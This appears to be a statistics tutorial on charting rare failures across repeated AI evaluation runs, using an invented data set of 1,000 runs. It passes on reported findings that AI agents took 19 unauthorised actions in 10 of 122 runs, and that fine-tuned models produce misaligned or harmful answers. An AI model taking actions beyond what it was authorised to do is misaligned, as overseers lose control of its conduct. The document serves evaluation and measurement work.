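# Visualising variability and rare failures in repeated AI evaluation runs

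## Repeated runs, rare failures and the example used throughout

In an AI evaluation, researchers give an AI system a set of tasks and score its outputs. Many of these systems are large language models, programs that take a text and compute the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write an answer, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Unlikely tokens come up more often at high temperatures, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At any temperature above 0, the same system can answer the same question differently each time. Most of the answers may be harmless and a few dangerous, so an evaluator who has collected a thousand of them needs a picture that shows both what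 the system usually does and how often it does something dangerous.

A run is one complete execution of a system on one task or prompt, ending in an output that a judge scores. A run can be a single chat answer or an hours-long session in which the system operates a computer. The judge is sometimes a person, but often a second language model following written instructions.

### What a single run leaves out

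Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how well one run represents many. He gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public) and repeated each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the verdict from many runs 92.5% of the time with all temperatures pooled, and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

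Those agreement figures concern the usual verdict, and a rare failure is by definition a departure from it. If a system complies with some harmful request once in 200 runs, its usual verdict is refusal, and a single run will match that verdict 99.5% of the time. Even a set of 20 runs will include a case of compliance only about one time in ten. Agreement between runs can therefore be high even when the failure rate would worry anyone who deploys the system at scale.

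### Why deterministic runs do not solve the problem

Outputs still vary between runs when the temperature is set to 0, even though the software no longer draws anything at random, so repetition is still necessary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that commercial interfaces to language models are not deterministic even at this setting. Computers round numbers at every step, so the sum of the same numbers can change very slightly with the order of addition. Servers also process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size, which varies with load, affects that order. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the company names this varying load as the primary cause.

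*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a rounding error becomes a different answer. A recipe reads "sugar, flour, and", and the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny numerical disturbance reverses their order, so greedy decoding picks "butter", and everything after it may differ. Larsen found that between 5% and 12% of requests still changed label across five runs at temperature 0. Some of these changes came from the judge, and for one model at least 9 of the 81 changes were due to judge noise alone.

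Better engineering can remove most of this variation, at some cost in speed. The more serious objection, which Joshi and colleagues set out formally, applies even when the engineering works perfectly. Fix a prompt, and let *q* be the probability that an output sampled for it is harmful. Greedy decoding yields one output. If that output is harmless, the evaluator records a risk of exactly zero for the prompt, whether *q* is zero or one in five, and repeating the run changes nothing because the same text comes back. Someone who draws *k* independent outputs from the same model meets at least one harmful output with probability

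1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*,

which for small *q* is roughly *k* times *q*. With *q* at 1% and 16 draws it comes to about 15%. The harmful outputs lie in the part of the distribution that greedy decoding never visits, so no amount of care in scoring the greedy output will reveal them.

The same paper gives an example of one such prompt. Its greedy output was safe, but human labellers marked 3 of 16 outputs as harmful. The researchers chose this prompt as an illustration, so 3 in 16 is not an estimate for prompts in general, and the caption to their comparison across models refers to simulations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is a better source of measurements. It tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests, worded plainly and without any trick to get past the models' safety training. For each request, it scored one greedy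 output and 10,000 outputs sampled at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy output to 1.6% of the requests, but at least one harmful output in 10,000 to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama-3.1-8B on greedy outputs but was about ten percentage points lower after sampling, so the greedy figures did not rank the models reliably.

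The larger numbers call for caution because "at least one in 10,000" is not a failure rate and can only grow as samples accumulate. It is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless outputs would mark about 63% of requests even if every output were harmless. The result for Olmo-3-7B reduces this concern somewhat. If the judge erred equally often on every model, its errors could account for at most about 18 of Llama's 74 points. All five models are small by current standards, and these results don't show how large the gap is for the biggest commercial systems.

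Deterministic runs still have uses. Joshi and colleagues themselves keep them for debugging, for audits that require an exact replay, and for checking that a software update has changed nothing. And if an operator serves only greedy outputs, a sampled failure rate doesn't describe the system people use. But users word their requests differently from the evaluator, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewrites of a request can shift the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. A safe greedy output for one phrasing is therefore weak evidence about another. Greedy runs can also overstate the failure rate, because when the greedy output is harmful, the evaluator records certain failure for a prompt on which sampling might produce harm only part of the time.

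### Seeds, failures and three different rates

Repeated runs differ because of random choices, and a seed is the number that fixes those choices. A training seed fixes the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples, so changing it produces a new model. A sampling seed fixes the random choices made when a trained model generates text, so changing it produces a new run of the same model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained each of their models once per data set with a single training seed, then generated ten responses to each open-ended prompt at temperature 1. Those responses can show how much one trained model's output varies, but not how much the results would have changed if the researchers had trained the model again.

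A failure is a run whose score crosses a harm threshold, which the evaluator must fix before seeing the results. Otherwise it is too easy to shift the threshold slightly and gain or lose a few failures, which matters a great deal when there are only a few. Typical behaviour means where the scores of most runs centre and how widely they usually spread.

"The failure rate" can refer to any of three quantities:

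- The **true failure rate** is the probability that a new run under the same conditions fails. Nobody observes it directly.
- The **observed failure rate** is the number of failures divided by the number of runs in the sample.
- The **perceived failure rate** is the rate that a reader believes after looking at a display of the sample.

The gap between the true and observed failure rates depends mainly on the number of evaluation runs, and a better chart cannot shrink it. The gap between the observed rate and the rate a reader perceives depends on the chart, which may hide six failures or make them look like sixty. At a million runs a day in deployment, a failure rate of 0.6% means 6,000 failures daily and a rate of 0.06% means 600, so a reader who confuses the two will misjudge what safeguards the system needs.

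Every display of repeated runs should therefore give readers an accurate sense of the observed failure rate and keep typical behaviour visible. A page that reproduces the six worst outputs in full makes the failures vivid but doesn't show what the other runs were like or how many there were. A single average summarises the runs but hides rare failures.

### Evaluations that give each output two scores

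Evaluators usually want to know more about an output than how harmful it is, and many evaluations now record two scores for each one. This is common in research on emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model to become harmful across many subjects after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow one. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether innocuous training data could have a similar effect. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 exchanges that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture and contained no harmful content. They then generated 150 answers to each of eight open-ended prompts, for a total of 1,200.

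GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, served as the judge. It gave each answer two separate scores from 0 to 100, one for coherence, meaning whether the answer makes sense as a reply to the question, and one for alignment with human values. The researchers computed each score as an average over the judge's 20 most likely tokens, weighted by probability, which gives a finer score than the single number the judge wrote. An answer counted as misaligned if its coherence was above 50 and its alignment below 30. Of 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.88%) were misaligned. A second model, which they fine-tuned on 200 harmless question-and-answer pairs with a scatological theme, gave 47 misaligned answers out of 1,039 coherent ones (4.52%).

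The coherence score is included because fine-tuning can damage a model, which may then produce muddled text that earns a low alignment score without being harmful advice. The coherence cut-off keeps such text out of the count. It also changes the denominator, so the rate differs from the 4.5% that the same 54 answers represent among all 1,200 the model generated. The rate also depends on the choice of cut-offs and judge. Gupta and colleagues re-scored the same answers under other settings and obtained rates from 3.7% to 12.9%.

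Other groups use the same pair of scores. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) keeps both cut-offs and also requires the answer to fall outside the subject of the fine-tuning data. Domingues and colleagues keep 30 and 50 as default cut-offs, but replace general alignment with separate scores for eight kinds of misbehaviour and use two judges from different model families.

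A percentage discards most of what the two scores contain. An answer with an alignment of 29 and a coherence of 51 adds as much to the 5.88% as a highly coherent answer with an alignment of 2, though the second is surely more alarming. In their checklist for other researchers, Gupta and colleagues ask for several outputs per prompt, the distribution of outcomes alongside the summary figures, and an explicit base rate when the behaviour is rare. Because each run has two scores, a chart with two axes is the natural way to show the distribution.

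### The invented data set

Such charts are easier to compare fairly when they all show the same data, so this report uses one example data set throughout. The data are invented and are not evidence about any real AI system. They consist of 1,000 independent runs of an imaginary system on one task under fixed conditions, each with its own sampling seed. An imaginary judge gives each run two scores from 0 to 100, one for quality and one for harmfulness. Higher harmfulness scores are worse, unlike the alignment scores above. The failure threshold is a harmfulness score of 80.

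| | Ordinary runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 994 | 6 |
| Quality | mean 70, standard deviation 8 | 20, 34, 48, 62, 76 and 90 |
| Harmfulness | mean 15, standard deviation 5 | between 82 and 98, mean 90 |

The observed failure rate is 6 in 1,000, or 0.6%, about a tenth of the rate that Gupta and colleagues found with their first data set. The true failure rate is unknown, as it would be in a real evaluation, and six failures are too few to estimate it precisely.

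The standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from their mean. If scores on ordinary runs follow a bell curve, about 95% of those runs score between 54 and 86 for quality, and about 95% score between 5 and 25 for harmfulness. The harmfulness threshold of 80 is 13 standard deviations above the ordinary mean, so an ordinary run has no realistic chance of crossing it.

The failures' quality scores, by contrast, are scattered. Two of them, 62 and 76, are within one standard deviation of the mean of the ordinary runs, so a reader who saw only the quality scores could not identify them as failures. The one at 90 would rank among the best outputs in the sample. This pattern is plausible for a dangerous system, since a clear and competent answer to a harmful request is worse than a clumsy one. It also causes problems for any plotting method that relies on failures clustering, because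 the six points lie far from the ordinary runs and mostly far from each other.

Real scores are messier. Some runs land just below the threshold, judges disagree, and a few apparent failures turn out to be scoring mistakes when someone reads them. The example deliberately omits these problems so that there is no dispute about which runs failed. Any gap between 0.6% and the rate a reader perceives must then come from the display or from how the reader interprets it.

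## Failure rates, intervals and error bars

Six of the 1,000 runs in the example failed. A second batch of 1,000 from the same system would probably contain some other number of failures, so an evaluator needs to know how far to trust the six before drawing it. The usual model for such a count is the binomial distribution. It assumes that each run either fails or doesn't, that every run has the same probability *p* of failing, and that the runs are independent. The invented data meet these conditions by construction. Real evaluations often don't, since runs that share a prompt or a trained model tend to fail together. Under the model, the probability of exactly *k* failures in *n* runs is

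P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* runs fail. If the true failure rate were exactly 0.6%, a batch of 1,000 would contain exactly six failures only 16% of the time. It would contain three or fewer about 15% of the time, and ten or more about 8% of the time.

### An interval for the failure rate

An evaluator knows the number of failures but not the true failure rate, *p*. The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, gives the range of *p* for which the observed count would be unsurprising. For six failures in 1,000 runs, the 95% interval is about 0.22% to 1.30%. If *p* were at the lower limit, 1,000 runs would produce six or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and six or fewer would be equally rare at the upper limit. If the evaluation were repeated many times, at least 95% of the intervals calculated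 this way would contain the true failure rate.

The upper limit, 1.30%, is about six times the lower limit, 0.22%. At a million runs a day, these limits correspond to 13,000 and 2,200 failures. More runs narrow the interval slowly. With 60 failures in 10,000 runs, it would be about 0.46% to 0.77%, which is a little under a third as wide for ten times as many runs.

Many people instead use a shortcut, taking 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary across repeated samples. For an observed failure rate *r*, it is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), here about 0.24 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0.12% to 1.08%.

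The normal approximation can give a misleading interval when a sample contains only a handful of failures, even if the result looks close to the exact answer. It assumes that the failure rates observed in repeated samples form a symmetric bell curve, and that the sample gives a good estimate of the curve's width. Neither assumption holds with so few failures. The count can't fall below zero but can rise well above its expected value, so the distribution is lopsided. A sample that happens to contain too few failures also has too small a standard error, so the evaluator gets both a low estimate and a narrow interval.

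Suppose the true failure rate is 0.6% and each batch has 1,000 runs. The shortcut interval lies entirely below the true rate about 6% of the time and entirely above it less than 0.5% of the time, so nearly all of its errors make the system look safer than it is. The Clopper-Pearson interval misses about 2% of the time in each direction. With one to three failures in 1,000 runs, the shortcut gives a negative lower limit. With no failures, its interval has zero width, so that case needs separate methods.

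Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who develops statistical tools for AI evaluation, writes in a footnote to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) that the same formula is largely accurate for large benchmarks but poor for samples of fewer than 30 or for data that don't follow a bell curve. Checking only the sample size is too lenient when failures are rare. A thousand runs is far more than 30, but if only six of them fail, the precision of the failure rate depends mostly on those six failures.

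### How many runs it takes to see a failure

An evaluation may also miss a rare failure altogether. If runs are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a true failure rate of 0.6%, that chance is 11% for 20 runs and 45% for 100. It reaches 95% when (1 − *p*)^*n*, the probability that no run fails, falls to 0.05. This happens at *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), or about 498 runs.

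The figure of 498 runs assumes that the true failure rate equals the observed rate of 0.6%. If the true rate were 0.22%, the bottom of the Clopper-Pearson interval, 498 runs would have about a two-in-three chance of producing at least one failure, and a 95% chance would require roughly 1,360 runs.

A single observed failure also gives only a poor estimate of the failure rate. In a batch of 20 runs, the observed rate is either zero or at least 5%. This system fails in 0.6% of runs, so a chart of 20 runs would show no failures about nine times out of ten and would otherwise overstate the rate at least eightfold. No choice of chart can fix this, because 20 runs can't produce an observed rate of 0.6%.

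### Counting runs or counting actions

These calculations count runs and give each run one verdict. When a system operates software over a long session, a single run can contain several harmful actions, so evaluators have to decide whether to count runs or actions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported in August 2026 finding 19 actions that the systems were not authorised to take, in 10 of 122 runs.

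Ten of the 122 runs contained a failure, a rate of 8.2%. The 19 failing actions come to 15.6 per 100 runs, and labelling that figure "15.6%" on a chart would nearly double the apparent failure rate. It isn't a percentage, because one run can contain several failing actions and the figure could exceed 100. A third method divides the failing actions by all the actions the systems took. If each run had involved 100 actions, for example, the rate would be 19 in 12,200, or 0.16%, about fifty times smaller than the share of runs with a failure.

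The share of runs is a failure rate as defined here, and the binomial model applies to it if the runs are independent and have the same underlying rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 10 in 122 is then about 4% to 15%. The formula doesn't apply to the 19 actions, because actions within a run aren't independent. A system that has gone beyond its instructions once may well be in a situation, or following a plan, that leads it to do so again.

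The number of actions in each affected run still matters. Nineteen actions in ten affected runs average 1.9 per run, but this could mean that nine runs contained one action each and the tenth contained ten, or that almost every run contained two. People who design safeguards would treat these cases differently. A chart should therefore give the rate as "10 of 122 runs" and separately show the number of actions in each affected run.

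### What a mean with an error bar does to the example

The commonest chart in AI evaluation reports neither of these. It shows an average score as a dot or a bar, with an error bar around it. In the example, 994 ordinary runs have a mean harmfulness of 15 and six failures have a mean of 90, so the overall mean is

(994 × 15 + 6 × 90) / 1,000 = 15.45.

The standard deviation of all 1,000 scores is about 7.7. Dividing by the square root of 1,000 gives a standard error of 0.24, and the 95% interval for the mean runs from about 15.0 to 15.9. Without the six failures, the mean would be 15.0. These are the most important runs in the data set, but they move the dot marking the mean by less than two pixels in a chart 400 pixels tall with an axis from 0 to 100.

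The failures also make the error bar about 50% longer, from 0.31 points on each side to 0.47. A reader can't notice this without a second chart that leaves the failures out. Even a reader who noticed couldn't tell what caused the extra length, because a system whose ordinary runs varied somewhat more would produce the same bar. The shift in the mean is also ambiguous, since a system that never failed but scored 0.45 points worse on every run would have its dot in the same place.

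The chart accurately shows how well the evaluator knows the mean, which is what someone needs to compare the average harmfulness of two systems. It misleads readers who take the error bar as a description of the runs themselves.

### Readers take precision for uniformity

The length of that bar reflects inferential uncertainty, the imprecision of the estimated mean. The bar shrinks as runs accumulate, and with a million runs it would be too short to see. Collecting more runs wouldn't reduce outcome variability, which is how much individual runs differ from one another, so the standard deviation of the harmfulness scores would stay near 7.7.

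Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, tested whether readers distinguish uncertainty about an average from variability in individual outcomes. They recruited 2,400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to imagine a contest in which whoever slides a boulder farther across ice wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Players could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 metres for the standard one. Slides with each boulder had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would beat the standard one 57% of the time.

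Some participants saw the two means with 95% confidence intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean. Others saw the same means with what the researchers call 95% prediction intervals, which extend 1.96 standard deviations either side, covering about 95% of individual slides. The analysis kept the 1,743 people who passed an attention check. When the caption matched the chart, people who saw confidence intervals put their chance of winning with the special boulder at 86% on average, compared with 67% for people who saw prediction intervals. The confidence-interval group was also willing to pay more for the boulder, 80 Ice Dollars compared with 50. A player maximising expected winnings would have paid at most 17.5.

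Captions that described both kinds of interval, whichever one the chart showed, only narrowed the gap in willingness to pay to 72 versus 54. If an evaluator plots the mean with its interval and mentions the spread of the runs in the caption, many readers will probably still rely on the chart.

The second experiment is more relevant to AI evaluation because it measured beliefs about variability directly. After seeing a chart, each of the 1,830 participants in the analysis distributed 100 balls over 20 distance ranges to show where 100 slides would land. Participants estimated the means well with every chart. But for the smaller of two treatment effects, people who had seen confidence intervals built distributions with an average standard deviation of about 11 metres, well below the true 15.3. Among those who had seen prediction intervals or an animation of individual slides, the standard deviations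 averaged about 17.5 metres. Drawing the confidence intervals on the wider axis used for the prediction intervals reduced what people would pay from 88 to 70 Ice Dollars, but they still underestimated the variability by much the same amount.

These participants were members of the public, and Hofman and colleagues left open whether experts would do better. Zhang, Heck and colleagues tested this with medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track faculty in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (2023). In three preregistered randomised experiments, participants saw the same scientific findings plotted with inferential uncertainty, outcome variability or both. Experts who saw only inferential uncertainty also substantially overestimated treatment effects. Those who saw both were more accurate, and their other impressions of the results were unchanged on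 average. The researchers recommend plotting individual data points beside the estimates wherever possible.

Kim, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) found in *Putting scientific results in perspective* that readers given only the difference between two means tend to overestimate how effective a treatment is. Adding confidence intervals can make the overestimate worse.

The 57% in the boulder game is a "probability of superiority", the chance that a random outcome from one group beats a random outcome from the other. Dean Eckles, in *Confusions about inference, prediction, and probability of superiority* (2023), accepts that people, including experts, mistake certainty about means for certainty about individual outcomes. But he criticises this measure because it can differ sharply from the share of people who benefit from a treatment. In an example he takes from the statistician David Hand, three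 people would score 5, 1 and 3 without a treatment and 0, 2 and 4 with it. Two of the three benefit, yet a treated score beats an untreated one in only three of the nine possible pairings. Jessica Hullman, a co-author of the boulder study, added in the comments that the value of showing variability depends on the decision a reader has to make.

The objection barely weakens the boulder results, since a player there does face a separate opponent, and Eckles grants that the measure suits such a contest. It doesn't affect the ball experiment. Hullman's point applies more directly to AI. A company choosing the cheaper of two equally safe systems may need only the average cost, but one deciding whether to release a system that occasionally does something dangerous needs to know about individual runs.

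The boulder study's results give good reason to expect that a mean with a confidence interval will make an AI system look more consistent than it is, but they don't show that a prediction interval would reveal rare failures. The boulder slides followed a bell curve, which the mean and standard deviation describe completely. In the example, a bar of 1.96 standard deviations around the mean harmfulness would stretch from about 0 to 30, and the mildest failure is at 82. An interval designed to cover 95% of runs can miss the worst 0.6%. The animation in the boulder study had the same limitation, because the researchers removed the frames in which a slide fell outside the 95% range. That was reasonable for their question, but in an AI evaluation it would remove the failures.

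### One standard error or a 95% interval

According to Arawjo, most error bars in AI developers' charts extend one standard error each way. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but he argues that readers assume it almost certainly does. He recommends labelled 95% confidence intervals instead.

Arawjo surveyed current practice informally, largely from charts he had come across in the previous month. Google DeepMind gave accuracies plus or minus a standard error for a mathematics system. Scale AI, which runs public leaderboards, printed a plus-or-minus figure labelled only "range". Anthropic said it had computed its error bars by bootstrap sampling, which repeatedly redraws a sample from the data, but didn't specify whether they showed a standard error or a confidence interval. The only report he found with 95% intervals came from METR, which measures how long a task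 AI systems can complete, and he thought those bars were almost too pale to see. Many evaluations have no error bars. Arawjo cites a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks in which only 16% ran any statistical test.

For a rare failure, a standard error bar and a 95% interval differ substantially. In the example, a bar of one standard error either side of the observed rate runs from 0.36% to 0.84%. A reader who takes it for a 95% interval will plan for at most 8,400 failures in a million runs, but the Clopper-Pearson interval extends to 13,000.

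Unlabelled error bars are an old problem, even in visualisation research. Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, reviewed 163 papers from a leading conference on information visualisation. Of the 46 that displayed sample means, 36 used error bars, and 22 of those did not label them. The labelled bars showed six different quantities, including the standard error, the standard deviation and the full range.

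### Bars that fade at the ends

Arawjo's second proposal is to replace the hard-ended error bar with one that fades. The 95% interval is a solid block, and the colour fades beyond it to 20% opacity at the limits of the 99% interval and 2% at the limits of the 99.9% interval. A value just outside the 95% interval then looks slightly less plausible than one just inside, whereas a conventional bar makes it look ruled out.

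He adapted the idea from Correll and Gleicher. In their first experiment, 96 people each saw 36 charts of one type, with estimates presented as polling results, snowfall forecasts or payouts from a fund. Each chart had a red dot above or below the estimate. Participants judged whether the real outcome would be higher or lower than the dot, how confident they were, and how likely the dot's value was.

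When people looked at ordinary bar charts with error bars, they judged a dot inside the bar more likely than one the same distance above the top, although both were equally likely. Psychologists call this within-the-bar bias. It disappeared with fading bars, violin plots (symmetrical shapes that are wide where values are likely) and modified box plots. People also drew the expected conclusion about the direction of the real outcome 88.5% of the time with fading bars, 89.2% with violin plots and 87.4% with box plots, compared with 83.2% with bar charts.

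These results are stronger evidence for removing the bar than for adding the fade. The box plots had hard edges and did almost as well, so most of the gain may come from drawing a mark that is symmetrical about the estimate. However, people reported slightly more confidence with the fading and violin plots than with the other two, about 5.1 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Arawjo's version sets its opacity differently from the experiment's plot, and he reports no test of it with readers.

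A follow-up with 48 people compared error bars on a chart with a margin of error given only in the text, as some evaluators might prefer. Participants followed the estimate in 91.6% of trials when the chart had error bars. When they had to read the margin and imagine it on the chart, this fell to 62.2%, and they were more confident in their answers.

A fading bar can be useful for a rare failure if the evaluator draws it around the failure rate. The intervals for the example show how different it would look around the mean:

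| Interval | Opacity at its limits | Mean harmfulness | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | solid | 15.0 to 15.9 | 0.22% to 1.30% |
| 99% | 20% | 14.8 to 16.1 | 0.15% to 1.56% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 14.7 to 16.2 | 0.10% to 1.89% |

The fade around the failure rate shows that the true rate could be double the observed one, and that the uncertainty extends further upwards than downwards. The bar around the mean is 1.6 points long, including its palest edge, and the failures begin 66 points higher on the same scale.

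Neither bar shows individual runs, so a reader can't tell whether the failures barely crossed the threshold of 80 or scored 98, or see that one of them was among the best outputs for quality. Correll and Gleicher left out individual data deliberately, because their participants had to judge an estimate, and they worried that viewers would confuse the distribution of the error with the distribution of the data. This confusion is a particular risk with AI evaluations. The pale ends of the bar show unlikely values of the mean, but a reader who knows that failures are rare may take them for the rare runs. With 100,000 runs at the same failure rate, the fading bar around the mean would shrink to about 0.16 points, and about 600 failures would lie outside it.

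## Variation between seeds, prompts and judgements

In most evaluations, runs come in groups. An evaluator writes several prompts and runs the system many times on each, or fine-tunes several models on the same data and tests each one. Runs in a group tend to fail together, so the binomial interval can be misleading, and a chart that pools all the runs doesn't show which groups the failures came from.

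### One failure rate, two arrangements

If the 1,000 runs in the example came from 20 prompts with 50 runs each, all six failures could fall on one prompt, giving it an observed failure rate of 12% while the other 19 had none. Or six prompts could have one failure each, a rate of 2% on each of those six. The overall rate is 0.6% in both cases, and a pooled chart of the scores could look identical. An engineer would respond to them differently, because six failures on one prompt suggest that something about that request triggers the failure, while failures spread across six prompts don't point to any one request. In the first case, an operator might be able to block similar requests.

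Chance is a poor explanation for the clustered arrangement. If every prompt had the same true failure rate, six failures would all occur on a single prompt in about one in four million batches. They would occur on six different prompts in 44% of batches, so a system with the same low failure rate on every prompt would often produce the scattered arrangement.

A grid of prompts by runs shows whether failures are clustered on one prompt or scattered across several. Each prompt has a row, each run is a cell in that row, and failures are dark. The clustered arrangement has six dark cells in one row, and the scattered one has a single dark cell in each of six rows. Each cell is a thousandth of the grid, so the dark share of the area equals the observed failure rate. The documentation for vitals, an evaluation package from the tidyverse family of tools for the R programming language, includes a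 small grid of this kind, with 25 questions down the side, three repetitions across, and a separate panel for each of three models.

Sorting the rows by number of failures makes a large grid easier to read. The order of the cells within a row usually means nothing, so a reader should ignore dark cells that line up in a column. A row with no dark cells is weak evidence that a prompt is safe, since a prompt with a true failure rate of 2% has no failures in 50 runs 36% of the time.

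With thousands of prompts the rows become too thin to see, and a histogram of failures per prompt works better. For the clustered arrangement, the histogram has 19 prompts with no failures and one with six. For the scattered arrangement, it has 14 prompts with no failures and six with one each. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a geochemistry simulator, recommends showing a similar histogram beside the average accuracy. It reports that 59% of the questions can flip between reruns even when the standard deviation of overall accuracy is only 5.5 points. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times and got a quality index with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100, yet 16 of its 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. Neither benchmark measures harm, but both show that results on individual prompts can vary between runs while the average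 stays steady.

### How much information grouped runs carry

The correlation within a prompt, *r*, measures how strongly runs on the same prompt tend to have the same outcome. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) defines it as the variance between groups divided by the total variance. The correlation is 0 if all prompts have the same failure rate, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does.

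*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a short derivation of what this correlation does to a count. Take *m* runs on one prompt, each with probability *p* of failing. Each run contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the number of failures. If the runs were independent, that would be all. With correlation, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of runs adds a further *r* × *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance is

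*m* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the equivalent number of independent runs. With 50 runs per prompt and *r* = 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so 1,000 runs are as informative as about 170 independent runs, and the standard error is 2.4 times what it would be with 1,000 independent runs.

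A correlation of 0.1 sounds negligible, but it is about what the clustered arrangement has:

| | Clustered | Scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a failure | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Observed failure rate on those prompts | 12% | 2% |
| Observed failure rate overall | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Estimated correlation within a prompt | 0.10 | 0 |
| Equivalent independent runs | about 170 | 1,000 |

Real correlations can be larger. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, ran each prompt 20 times and found a correlation of 0.258 between runs of the same prompt. Its 2,400 runs gave as much information as 407 independent ones.

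Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) show in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that whether the correction applies depends on whether the evaluator wants to estimate performance on new problems or on the ones tested. They gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, with two prompt templates and five runs of each combination. Correlations within a problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, and on average about 80% of the problems either passed all five runs or failed all five. An interval that pooled the runs was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. For performance on the same 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as necessary, because it treated lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random noise.

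When failures are rare, pooling mostly makes the standard error too small. For the clustered arrangement, the pooled standard error is 0.24 percentage points. The correct figure is 0.23 if only these 20 prompts matter, and 0.60 if they stand for a wider population of requests. If one request in 20 in that population is as dangerous as the bad prompt, an evaluator who wrote 20 new prompts would include none of the dangerous kind 36% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. An unlimited number of further runs on the old prompts would reduce the 0.60 by only 8%, whereas adding new prompts would reduce it steadily.

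The equivalent number of runs is useful for planning but isn't a real sample size. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against putting it into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary interval together with one from a model of the dependence. The paper also shows how published figures can omit the necessary information. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model gave four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the failure rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.22%. A grid with 328 rows for the prompts and five columns for the responses would have shown the actual rate.

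### The beta-binomial model

The usual model of the dependence is the beta-binomial, which lets the failure probability differ between prompts. The model draws each prompt's probability from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over the range from 0 to 1. The number of failures on that prompt follows a binomial distribution with that probability. The model has two parameters, the average probability and a concentration, κ, which determines how closely the prompts' probabilities cluster around the average. The correlation within a prompt is 1/(κ + 1), so *r* = 0.1 corresponds to κ = 9, and when κ is very large the model is close to the plain binomial.

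For 20 prompts with 50 runs each and an average failure rate of 0.6%, a binomial model and a beta-binomial model with κ = 9 both predict an average of six failures per batch. The standard deviation of that count is 2.4 under the binomial and 5.9 under the beta-binomial, and the probability of a batch with no failures rises from 0.2% to 12%. A batch with no failures is therefore much weaker evidence of safety when failures cluster on a few prompts.

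Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that repeated evaluations of language models often vary more than the binomial allows, especially when the models act as agents. They start from the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that search code for security flaws, adapts their approach and writes the model as

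ln(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = α + θᵢ − δⱼ.

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that system *i* succeeds on task *j*, θᵢ is the system's strength, δⱼ is the task's difficulty and α is a baseline. The number of successes in repeated runs follows a beta-binomial distribution with mean *p*ᵢⱼ and the same κ for all systems and tasks.

Buran and Čadek fitted their version to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a set of tasks that require software tools. Adding κ markedly improved the fit on both. The ranking of the systems hardly changed, but standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench*, with four passes per system and task, found the same improvement, with its beta-binomial model beating the binomial by 155 points (standard error 21) on a measure of predictive accuracy.

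The parameter κ measures the extra variation without explaining it. The cause may be that a system is unusually suited to one task, which a single strength and a single difficulty can't express, or that a server fault affected several runs together. Both papers model success on tasks, and a beta curve could fit rare harmful failures less well, particularly if a few prompts are dangerous and the rest are perfectly safe.

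### Training seeds and sampling seeds

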